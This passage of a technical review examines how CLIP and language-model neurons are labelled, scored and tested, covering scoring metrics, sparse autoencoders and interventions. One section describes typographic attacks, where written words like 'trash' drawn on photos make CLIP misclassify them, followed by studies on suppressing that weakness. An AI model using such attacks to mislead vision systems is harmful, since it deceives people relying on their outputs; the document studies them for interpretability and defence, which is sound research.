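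They found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect on what the rest of the network computes. The images that produced lower activations were often very different from the top images and could not be reliably predicted from them. This agrees with the difficulty people had in the percentile experiment.

A weighted sum suits a neuron that adds up evidence, but is less suitable for one that fires only when two things occur together. For example, if a neuron responds only to birds in flight, separate weights for "bird" and "flying" would still predict moderate activations for perched birds and aeroplanes.

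### Scoring a label on the whole dataset

The usual way to check a label is to show people a neuron's top images and ask whether the label fits. In a test of the CLIP-Dissect labels, Oikarinen and Weng showed online workers ten top images per neuron. On a scale from 1 to 5, the workers gave the labels an average of 3.57 and randomly chosen words an average of 2.61, so they were fairly lenient.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* brings together 18 ways of scoring a neuron's label, drawn from 19 earlier studies, in one framework. Each score compares the neuron's activation for every image with a record of whether that image shows the concept in the label. Because the scores differ mainly in how they make this comparison, the researchers could test them all on the same neurons.

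The framework measures how well the label predicts the neuron's firing, so its "recall" is what is usually called precision, and vice versa.

The researchers give the example of a neuron that fires only for pets. The dataset has six images, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. With the usual names, four possible labels score as follows.

| Label | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union |
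|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Intersection over union is the Jaccard similarity between the images that show the concept and the images that activate the neuron. It is the only one of the three scores that singles out "pet".

A test on only the top images measures precision, so the label "animal" scores as well as "pet". The test includes no images that would count against "animal", such as the bear and the monkey.

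The researchers turned this idea into two checks. The extra labels check, described earlier, makes a correct label too broad by adding it to random images. The missing labels check removes the correct label from a random half of the images that carry it. A good score should fall in both checks. The researchers ran them on vision and language models, including hidden neurons and output units, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A score passes if it falls for more than 90% of neurons in every version. The table gives some results for real models.

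| Score | Neurons whose score fell with missing labels | Neurons whose score fell with extra labels | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (their "recall") | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Recall (their "precision") | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Correlation, on top and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
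| Correlation, on all images | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |

Recall fell for about half the neurons in the missing labels check because removing labels at random is as likely to raise recall as to lower it. Three other scores also passed. The researchers got nearly the same results when they replaced the random extra labels with real broader categories.

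Most of the failures come from rare concepts. The framework classes the two-choice experiments with people as a version of AUC, here the chance of telling an image that activates the neuron from one that doesn't. Suppose a neuron fires for exactly the 1,000 lighthouses in a million images, and a label covers those lighthouses and 1,000 other images. The label is wrong about half the images it covers. But in a two-choice test, it fails to distinguish the two images only when the inactive one is among the extra 1,000, which happens about once in 1,000 trials. Even then a guess is right half the time, so the score falls only from 1 to 0.9995. This is another reason why success in the two-choice task is weak evidence that people have found the right concept.

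The AUROC values that Bareeva and colleagues reported for CLIP's rifle feature have the opposite weakness. They measure how often images of the concept activate the feature more than other images do, and they hardly fall when the label covers only a small part of what activates the feature.

Adding a few random images to the top ones doesn't solve the problem. The researchers scored labels on 25 images from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones, a type of sample that earlier studies of language models had used. For a rare concept, the random images will seldom include any that fit the label but not the concept, so a label that is too broad still scores well.

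The researchers also tested the scores on neurons whose correct labels they knew, such as output units. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation on all images reached 0.88, intersection over union 0.81, and precision alone only 0.67.

A whole-dataset score can also distinguish the worked example's two hypothetical lighthouse neurons, which share 200 top images. Suppose strong activations are 30, mid-range ones are 10 and the rest are 0.

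| Score for the label "lighthouse" | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, strong activations only | 95% | 95% |
| Intersection over union, strong activations only | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Intersection over union, strong and mid-range | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Correlation, all images | 0.21 | 0.82 |

Intersection over union passes both checks, but it cannot distinguish the neurons if the threshold admits only strong activations. Correlation needs no threshold, but a single number doesn't show whether a label fails because the neuron misses many examples or because the images in its mid-range show something else. Researchers still have to look at the images to find out. They also need to know which images in the whole dataset show the concept, and usually have to rely on another model to label them.

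### Scoring a neuron without a label

A score can also measure whether the images that activate a neuron resemble each other, without anyone naming what they show. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) developed such a score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* and used it to compare the neurons of CLIP ViT-L/14 with the features of sparse autoencoders.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. Its first half turns the layer's activations into a usually longer list of features and sets nearly all of them to zero. Its second half rebuilds the original activations from the few features that remain, and training makes this reconstruction more accurate. Because the autoencoder can use only a few features for each image, researchers hope each feature will come to represent a single concept.

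Pach and colleagues allowed about 20 active features per image. The last CLIP layer they studied has 768 neurons, and one of their autoencoders with four times as many features (3,072) reproduced about 74% of the variation in the layer's activations.

The monosemanticity score uses another image model, DINOv2, to measure the similarity s between every pair of images, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers also rescale the neuron's activations so that its lowest becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If a is the rescaled activation, the score is the weighted average

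MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

where n and m stand for two different images and the sums run over all pairs. Pairs in which both images activate the neuron strongly count most. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, but the reported scores, some of which reach 1.00, make sense only as a weighted average.

For example, suppose three images have rescaled activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.1. The first two have a similarity of 0.9, and the third has a similarity of 0.1 to the first and 0.2 to the second. The three pairs have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, so the score is 0.746 / 0.98, or about 0.76. The two pairs that include the third image get little weight because that image barely activates the neuron.

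In CLIP's last layer, Pach and colleagues obtained these results with the type of autoencoder that scored best.

| Units | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP neurons | 0.0135 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder features, same width | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Autoencoder features, four times as wide | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Autoencoder features, 64 times as wide | 0.13 | 1.00 |

The researchers conclude that the features are much more focused on single concepts than CLIP's own neurons. The neurons' average score was 0.0135 in all five layers they examined, with almost no variation between neurons. Taken at face value, these scores would mean CLIP has no concept neurons in these layers.

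Such uniform scores are suspicious, however, and the rescaling probably explains them. An autoencoder feature is zero for most images, so those images get no weight. The plain neurons have positive and negative activations, so after rescaling, an ordinary image would have a value near 0.5. Ordinary images then dominate the average because there are so many of them.

Suppose a plain neuron has its highest activation on 50 pictures of Spider-Man in a set of 50,000 images. These pictures have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, all other pairs average 0.0135, and every other image has a rescaled activation of 0.5. The neuron's score would still round to 0.0135. If the other images had a rescaled activation of 0, the score would be 0.9. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether a plain neuron's strong activations share a theme. A fairer comparison would first subtract each neuron's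 usual activation, then score its positive and negative activations separately.

The kind of neuron also matters. Most of the plain neurons in this study are coordinates of the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Goh and colleagues studied channels of a convolutional layer in RN50x4, where the network sets negative values to zero in each channel separately. This encourages concepts to line up with single channels during training, an effect that is missing for the coordinates of a running total.

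To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people two sets of images and asked in which set the images looked more similar and focused on the same thing. They collected three answers for each of 1,000 pairs of units from 71 online workers. The majority agreed with the score in 79% of cases. Agreement was only 56% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, but rose steadily as the difference grew. For differences above 0.8, the paper reports 93.5% in its text and 100% in its detailed results.

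The score covers the whole dataset, but each set shown to the workers contained only the 16 images that activated the unit most. In an autoencoder with 3,072 features, 20 of them active per image, the average feature is active for about 0.65% of images. That is more than 8,000 images in ImageNet's training set, from which the 16 were drawn, so the workers saw about 0.2% of the images that activate a typical feature. Their answers support the score as a measure of how alike the top images look, but they don't test how well it describes images with mid-range activations.

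The score is also less suited to multimodal neurons. DINOv2 was trained on images without captions, so its representations of a photograph of a spider and the printed word "spider" would probably have little similarity. A neuron that responded perfectly to both could therefore score lower than one that responded only to close-up photographs of spiders.

Other automated measures leave out the mid-range. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) summarize each neuron by averaging a foundation model's representations of the neuron's top images, typically 30 in their ImageNet experiments. They also use those images to measure how clear or polysemantic a neuron is. These measures can cover thousands of neurons quickly, but two neurons with the same top images would get the same result.

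### Testing a label on generated images

In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) take the 20 images that most activate a neuron, group them by appearance and use CLIP to propose labels for each group. To test each label, they generate images from it and count how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the photographs in the test dataset do.

This is useful when more than one label seems to fit the same top images. For one neuron in a ResNet-18, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", but only 26% of the images generated from the first label activated the neuron strongly, compared with 98% for the second.

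For a ResNet-50, the labels Ji and colleagues kept had an average rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for the CLIP-Dissect labels. But they had first dropped every label that scored below the initial average, which necessarily raises the average. Without this step, their method scored 72.9%. They also left out neurons whose strong activations do not stand out clearly from their usual level, so some of the remaining advantage may come from easier neurons.

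This rate measures recall on generated images, which top exemplars can't measure, but it doesn't measure precision. Images generated from the label "dog" would all activate the pet neuron, so "dog" would get a perfect score despite being too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* raises this objection to tests on generated images in general. The researcher knows that the generated images show the concept but not which other images do, so these tests favour labels that are too narrow. Tests on top exemplars favour labels that are too broad, so a label that does well on both kinds of test is more convincing than one that does well on only one.

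Generated images may also affect a network differently from photographs. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman, 2026) compared 793 photographs of scenes with generated versions meant to contain the same objects, using the 64 units of a late layer in InceptionV3, an image classifier. Average activation was lower for the generated images than for the photographs in 42 units when the generator used text alone, and in 53 when it also used the original photograph. If the kind of image made no difference, about half the units would be lower.

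Another of their comparisons shows a much larger difference but is less reliable. For each photograph, they counted the units that reached at least 80% of their highest activation on any photograph. Each photograph had 0.80 such units on average. Only 0.06 of these also reached the threshold for the image generated from text, and 0.16 for the image generated from the photograph.

Units chosen because they fired strongly for one image will probably fire less for any second image. A different photograph of the same kind of scene might also have failed to reach the threshold, and the study didn't include that control. The comparison of average activations doesn't select units this way, so it is better evidence of a difference. Sen Sarma and colleagues also found that moderate compression and mild blurring of the photographs did not fully reproduce the results, so poor image quality is unlikely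 to be the whole explanation.

In the method of Ji and colleagues, a low rate therefore does not prove a label wrong, because the neuron might respond to photographs of the concept but not to generated images of it. A high rate is more informative, since only 1% of ordinary photographs reach the threshold. The high rates are compatible with the finding about InceptionV3, because entering the top 1% is usually much easier than reaching 80% of a unit's maximum. A good control would be to collect photographs of the concept without looking at their activations, as Goh and colleagues did for the Trump neuron, and measure the rate for those too.

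Ji and colleagues tested only image classifiers. Their method could be useful for CLIP's multimodal neurons because researchers could generate photographs, drawings and printed words for the same concept and measure the rate for each separately.

### Are the neurons of language models mostly clean?

Much of the interest in sparse autoencoders comes from the belief that single neurons are hard to understand. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding because many neurons are polysemantic. Its example from an image model was an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars. In late 2026, some researchers argued that language model neurons are cleaner than this suggests.

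Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* makes the broadest claim, estimating that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. In November 2026, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. These MLP neurons differ in kind from most of the plain CLIP neurons that Pach and colleagues scored.

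Cammarata's 90% estimate is much stronger evidence of selectivity if it rests on examples from the whole of each pole than if it rests mainly on the strongest ones. Treating the positive and negative poles separately ensures that both ends of a neuron's range count, but the theme can still change along a pole, as it does along the East Africa neuron's positive pole. If the estimate rests mainly on each pole's strongest examples, it estimates how often those examples share a theme, much like the 76% that Goh and colleagues reported for CLIP.

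Read literally, the Anthropic finding is about what a neuron contributes at a single moment. The cat and car neuron could fit this finding, because most pictures that activate it show either a cat or a car, not both. So a neuron can contribute one concept at a time and still leave an observer unsure which concept a given activation stands for. Arora and colleagues instead address sparsity, which is about how many neurons are needed to describe the model's computation. A short list of neurons could still include some with two meanings.

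Cammarata's own method from 2021 could show how far below a neuron's maximum activation its proposed function still describes most of the examples, if the person labelling them didn't know that function.

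## Evidence from intervening on CLIP

Labels and scores show which images activate a neuron, but not how that activation affects CLIP's output. Researchers have to change the image or the network and measure how the output changes. This test doesn't depend on people interpreting images, unlike the 50-neuron survey or people's predictions of what happens when a square covers part of a photograph.

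The claim that a CLIP neuron represents rubbish bins may imply that CLIP links the printed word "trash" with pictures of bins, that this neuron encodes the link, and that it encodes nothing else. Each of these could be true without the next, and most interventions on CLIP test only one or two of them.

### Writing the wrong word on a picture

Goh and colleagues reasoned that if CLIP's neurons respond strongly to text, a misleading word might make the model misclassify an object. They called this a typographic attack. They drew a word in eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and ran the pictures through RN50x4. A linear probe trained on CLIP's activations then chose an ImageNet class for each picture. Without the added words, it chose correctly for 74.2% of the pictures. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the probe's top answer to the target class.

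| Text drawn | Intended class | Success rate | How the researchers found the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 95.4% | Inspecting neurons |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 62.2% | Searching class names |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% | Inspecting neurons |
| "$$$" | Piggy bank | 36.4% | Inspecting neurons |

One neuron they inspected responds to piggy banks, the words "price" and "cheap", and dollar signs. Another responds to waste containers and the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage". They found "shark", "pizza", "rifle" and "iPod" by trying short class names until some worked, without looking at neurons.

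The attacks are strong evidence that CLIP links words with pictures. None of the three texts found by examining neurons contains the name of its class, so CLIP must connect "meow" with cats in some way. The probe was also trained on photographs, so a word could change its prediction only by producing some of the same activations as the photographs. A few photographs of bins may have "trash" written on them, but photographs of Siamese cats seldom contain text.

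The attacks are much weaker evidence about any single neuron. Drawing a word on a picture changes the activations of many neurons at once, and the probe can use all of them. "Shark", which was not found by inspecting a neuron, did better than two of the three texts that were. Someone who knew nothing about CLIP's neurons might also have suggested "trash" for a bin. A more direct test would be to draw the word while holding the neuron at its activation on the original picture. If "trash" still succeeded 95% of the time, other neurons would be linking the word to the bin. Goh and colleagues did not report such a test.

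The success rates are not evidence that a neuron represents only one concept. The neuron that led to the choice of "trash", the most successful text in the table, also responds to necklaces.

### Three neurons per class

Goh and colleagues also trained a classifier that was limited to an average of three neurons per ImageNet class. The correct class was among its top five answers for 56.4% of pictures, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Its weights also made sense, with a dog neuron counting as evidence for huskies, papillons and border collies, and a string instrument neuron for guitars, cellos and banjos.

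This shows that small groups of neurons contain usable information about many classes. But the researchers added the classifier themselves, so the result doesn't show that CLIP uses the neurons this way when it matches a picture to a caption. It isn't about text either, because the pictures were ordinary ImageNet photographs.

The classifier would also work with neurons that each respond to several things, because a combination of neurons can identify a class even when no single neuron does. For example, if one neuron responds to bins and necklaces, and another to bins and letterboxes, a picture that excites both probably shows a bin.

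### Raising a single neuron

Goh and colleagues came closest to testing what a single neuron does when they checked their analysis of emotions. They had used a simplified formula for how CLIP matches images with text to work out which neurons contribute to sentences such as "I feel jealous". The analysis represented jealousy as a success neuron plus a grumpy neuron, and boredom as a relaxed neuron plus a grumpy one. To check these combinations, they ran a blank image through CLIP, raised the activation of the top neuron in each combination, and confirmed that the score for the matching emotion word went up.

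Only one neuron changed, so this is direct evidence that the neuron influences how CLIP matches images with words, but it does not rule out other effects. Goh and colleagues report that the scores rose but not by how much, and they give no scores for other words. Their analysis implies that some other scores would rise too, since a grumpy neuron contributes to both jealousy and boredom.

Some contributions would be hard to guess from a neuron's label. A neuron for the years 2000 to 2012 contributes to "embarrassed", and one for Asian culture contributes to "pressured". Even if a label accurately describes the images that excite a neuron, it may not describe everything CLIP uses the neuron for.

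Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, ran a similar check on a much larger scale. In CLIP ViT-B/32, they set one unit at a time to a high value and recorded how the probabilities of 5,000 words changed. Raising a quarter of the last layer's neurons in this way could steer the model toward about 50 of the words, compared with about 550 for a quarter of the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on that layer.

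The researchers conclude that features give much better control than neurons. But the autoencoder has 49,152 features, while the layer has 768 coordinates. If those coordinates are the "neurons" in the comparison, the samples contained about 12,000 features and 192 neurons, so each neuron gave access to about six times as many words as each feature. The features' advantage would then come from their number. The researchers also acknowledge that their measure doesn't show whether the words a unit promotes have related meanings.

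### Why switching neurons off can mislead

The opposite test is to switch a neuron off and see what CLIP can no longer do. Gandelsman and colleagues found that this test can understate a neuron's importance, because many neurons encode the same concept and later layers compensate for missing ones.

They demonstrated the problem in layer 9 of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32. When they replaced the activations of all the layer's neurons with averages, the model still classified 52.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly. They then left the activations in place and replaced only the part of their contribution to the output that passes through later attention heads. Accuracy fell to 29.6%. Removing less did more damage because the later layers still received their normal input in the second test, so they had nothing to compensate for. A small drop in accuracy after removing a neuron is therefore poor evidence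 that CLIP doesn't use it.

Gandelsman and colleagues described each neuron by the words that best matched its effect on the output. These words also fitted the ten images on which the neuron had the largest effect, which is some support for inferring concepts from images. But neurons often represented more than one concept. For example, one pushed the output toward both "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the mixture was easier to see in the top 50 images than in the top ten.

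They then tested whether such overlaps lead to mistakes. To make CLIP confuse dogs with deer, for example, they took the 100 neurons that mattered most to the distinction and found words that those neurons associated with deer. They used an image generator to make pictures of dogs that included the things those words named, and removed any picture that showed a deer or lacked a dog. On average, CLIP classified 22.7% of the pictures as deer, compared with 0.3% when the words came from random neurons. For four other pairs of classes, the rates were 5.3% to 8.0%, compared with at most 1.3% for random neurons.

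Most of the pictures did not cause CLIP to make an error. But the researchers had used the neurons' extra associations to predict the errors that did occur, which counts against the idea that these neurons represent only one concept.

### One neuron with several effects

In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) studied neurons in the last convolutional layer of CLIP RN50x16, the same kind that Goh and colleagues labelled in a smaller model. After this layer, attention heads combine the activations from different parts of the image into CLIP's final output. That output is the sum of each neuron's contributions through each head, so the researchers could calculate a neuron's effect without switching anything off.

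A one-word label suggests that a neuron always pushes the output in the same direction. Bu and Gandelsman tested this by replacing each neuron's varying contribution with its best single direction, which lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%. When they used a separate direction for each combination of neuron and head, accuracy did not fall. A neuron's effect therefore depends partly on which head it passes through. For instance, neuron 624 contributes most to the output for pictures of butterflies, but its contribution through head 21 is greatest for clothing with butterflies on it. Some neuron-head combinations still mixed unrelated concepts.

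The words that matched a neuron's effect did not always match its pictures. For neuron 624, the leading words were "wings", "butterfly" and "kite", which fit its pictures well. The pictures for neuron 2384 showed routers, but the words with the largest positive weights were "kobe" and "redmond". "Routers" came first only for the neuron's effect through one head. The method may explain part of this mismatch, since a single direction describes a whole neuron less accurately than it describes one path. The researchers also ranked the pictures by the size of the neuron's contribution, so these pictures are not quite the same as top exemplars.

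The same calculation could test the 2021 claim. A researcher could write "spider" on pictures, run them through RN50x4, and calculate how much each neuron contributes to any increase in the score for a caption about Spider-Man. If neuron 244 accounted for 80% of the increase, CLIP would be linking the word to the character mainly through that neuron. At 2%, the neuron's label might still describe what activates it, but CLIP would be making the link mainly through other neurons. No one appears to have published this test.

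### Stopping CLIP from reading

Other researchers have tried to protect CLIP from typographic attacks by disabling parts of it. These studies show how much of the network the attacks depend on.

Shah, Ilyas and Madry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, estimated how removing each small component of a CLIP model would change the model's answers. They chose which components to remove using 15 pairs of pictures, with and without misleading text, and did not try to label the components. Joseph and colleagues removed autoencoder features that were more active on pictures with added text. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, removed attention heads that gave unusual weight to the part of a picture containing text. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, also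 suppressed attention heads, but chose them without labelled pictures.

All four studies used the same 180 photographs of objects with misleading words attached, though Shah and colleagues tested only on photographs they had not used to choose the components.

| Study | CLIP model | What the researchers disabled | Accuracy with misleading text | Change in accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
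| Shah and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 300 components (0.4%) | 54% to 86% | No drop |
| Joseph and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 495 autoencoder features (1%) | 54% to 79% | −0.7 points |
| Hufe and colleagues | ViT-B | 8 of 144 attention heads | 54% to 85% | +0.6 points |
| Liu and colleagues | Average of five models | Selected attention heads | 46% to 82% | −1.0 point |

The table can't be used to rank the methods, because the models differ and 180 photographs are a small sample. The result shown for Hufe and colleagues is also their best, and their four larger models gained only 9 to 27 points on these photographs.

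In each study, disabling a small part of the network greatly reduced the influence of text and hardly affected object recognition. Hufe and colleagues also found that removing the heads made ViT-B much worse at reading in general. Its accuracy at picking the word shown in a picture from a short list fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. The result therefore shows how text reaches CLIP's output, but not where the model connects the word "spider" with pictures of spiders. A multimodal neuron further along could lose its response to text because less information about text reaches it.

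Liu and colleagues' study is the most relevant to top-activating images, because one of their ways of choosing which heads to suppress relied only on the images that activate a head's features. They obtained these features by training an auxiliary network that analyses each head separately. Some features responded to images that looked alike, such as photographs of mallards. Others responded to images that shared little except similar lettering, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". Suppressing the heads whose features had the least similar images produced the rise from 46% to 82%. The images were therefore a correct guide to which heads help CLIP read, but this is a much broader property than selectivity for one concept, and the features are not CLIP's own neurons.

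### Neurons whose role is not in the pictures

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, reduced the success rate of typographic attacks on OpenAI's CLIP from 50.5% to 7.5% by editing the activations of about 0.02% of its neurons. These neurons have a function other than representing text, although that result alone could suggest that they are neurons for text.

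When a vision transformer processes a picture, a few patches, usually in plain areas of background, take on extremely large values. These patches lose the information about their own part of the picture and store information about the whole picture. The neurons that Jiang and colleagues edited determine which patches this happens to. The researchers used text-recognition software to find the misleading word, then moved the large values to the patches that contained it, which erased the word from CLIP's internal representation of the picture. Painting over the word in the picture worked equally well, with a success rate of 7.6%.

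Setting these neurons to zero in another CLIP model, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, reduced its accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%. But Jiang and colleagues point out that researchers cannot discover what the neurons do by looking for image features that accompany their activations. The top-activating images for one of these neurons might well show large areas of sky or blank wall, which would make "sky" seem a reasonable label.
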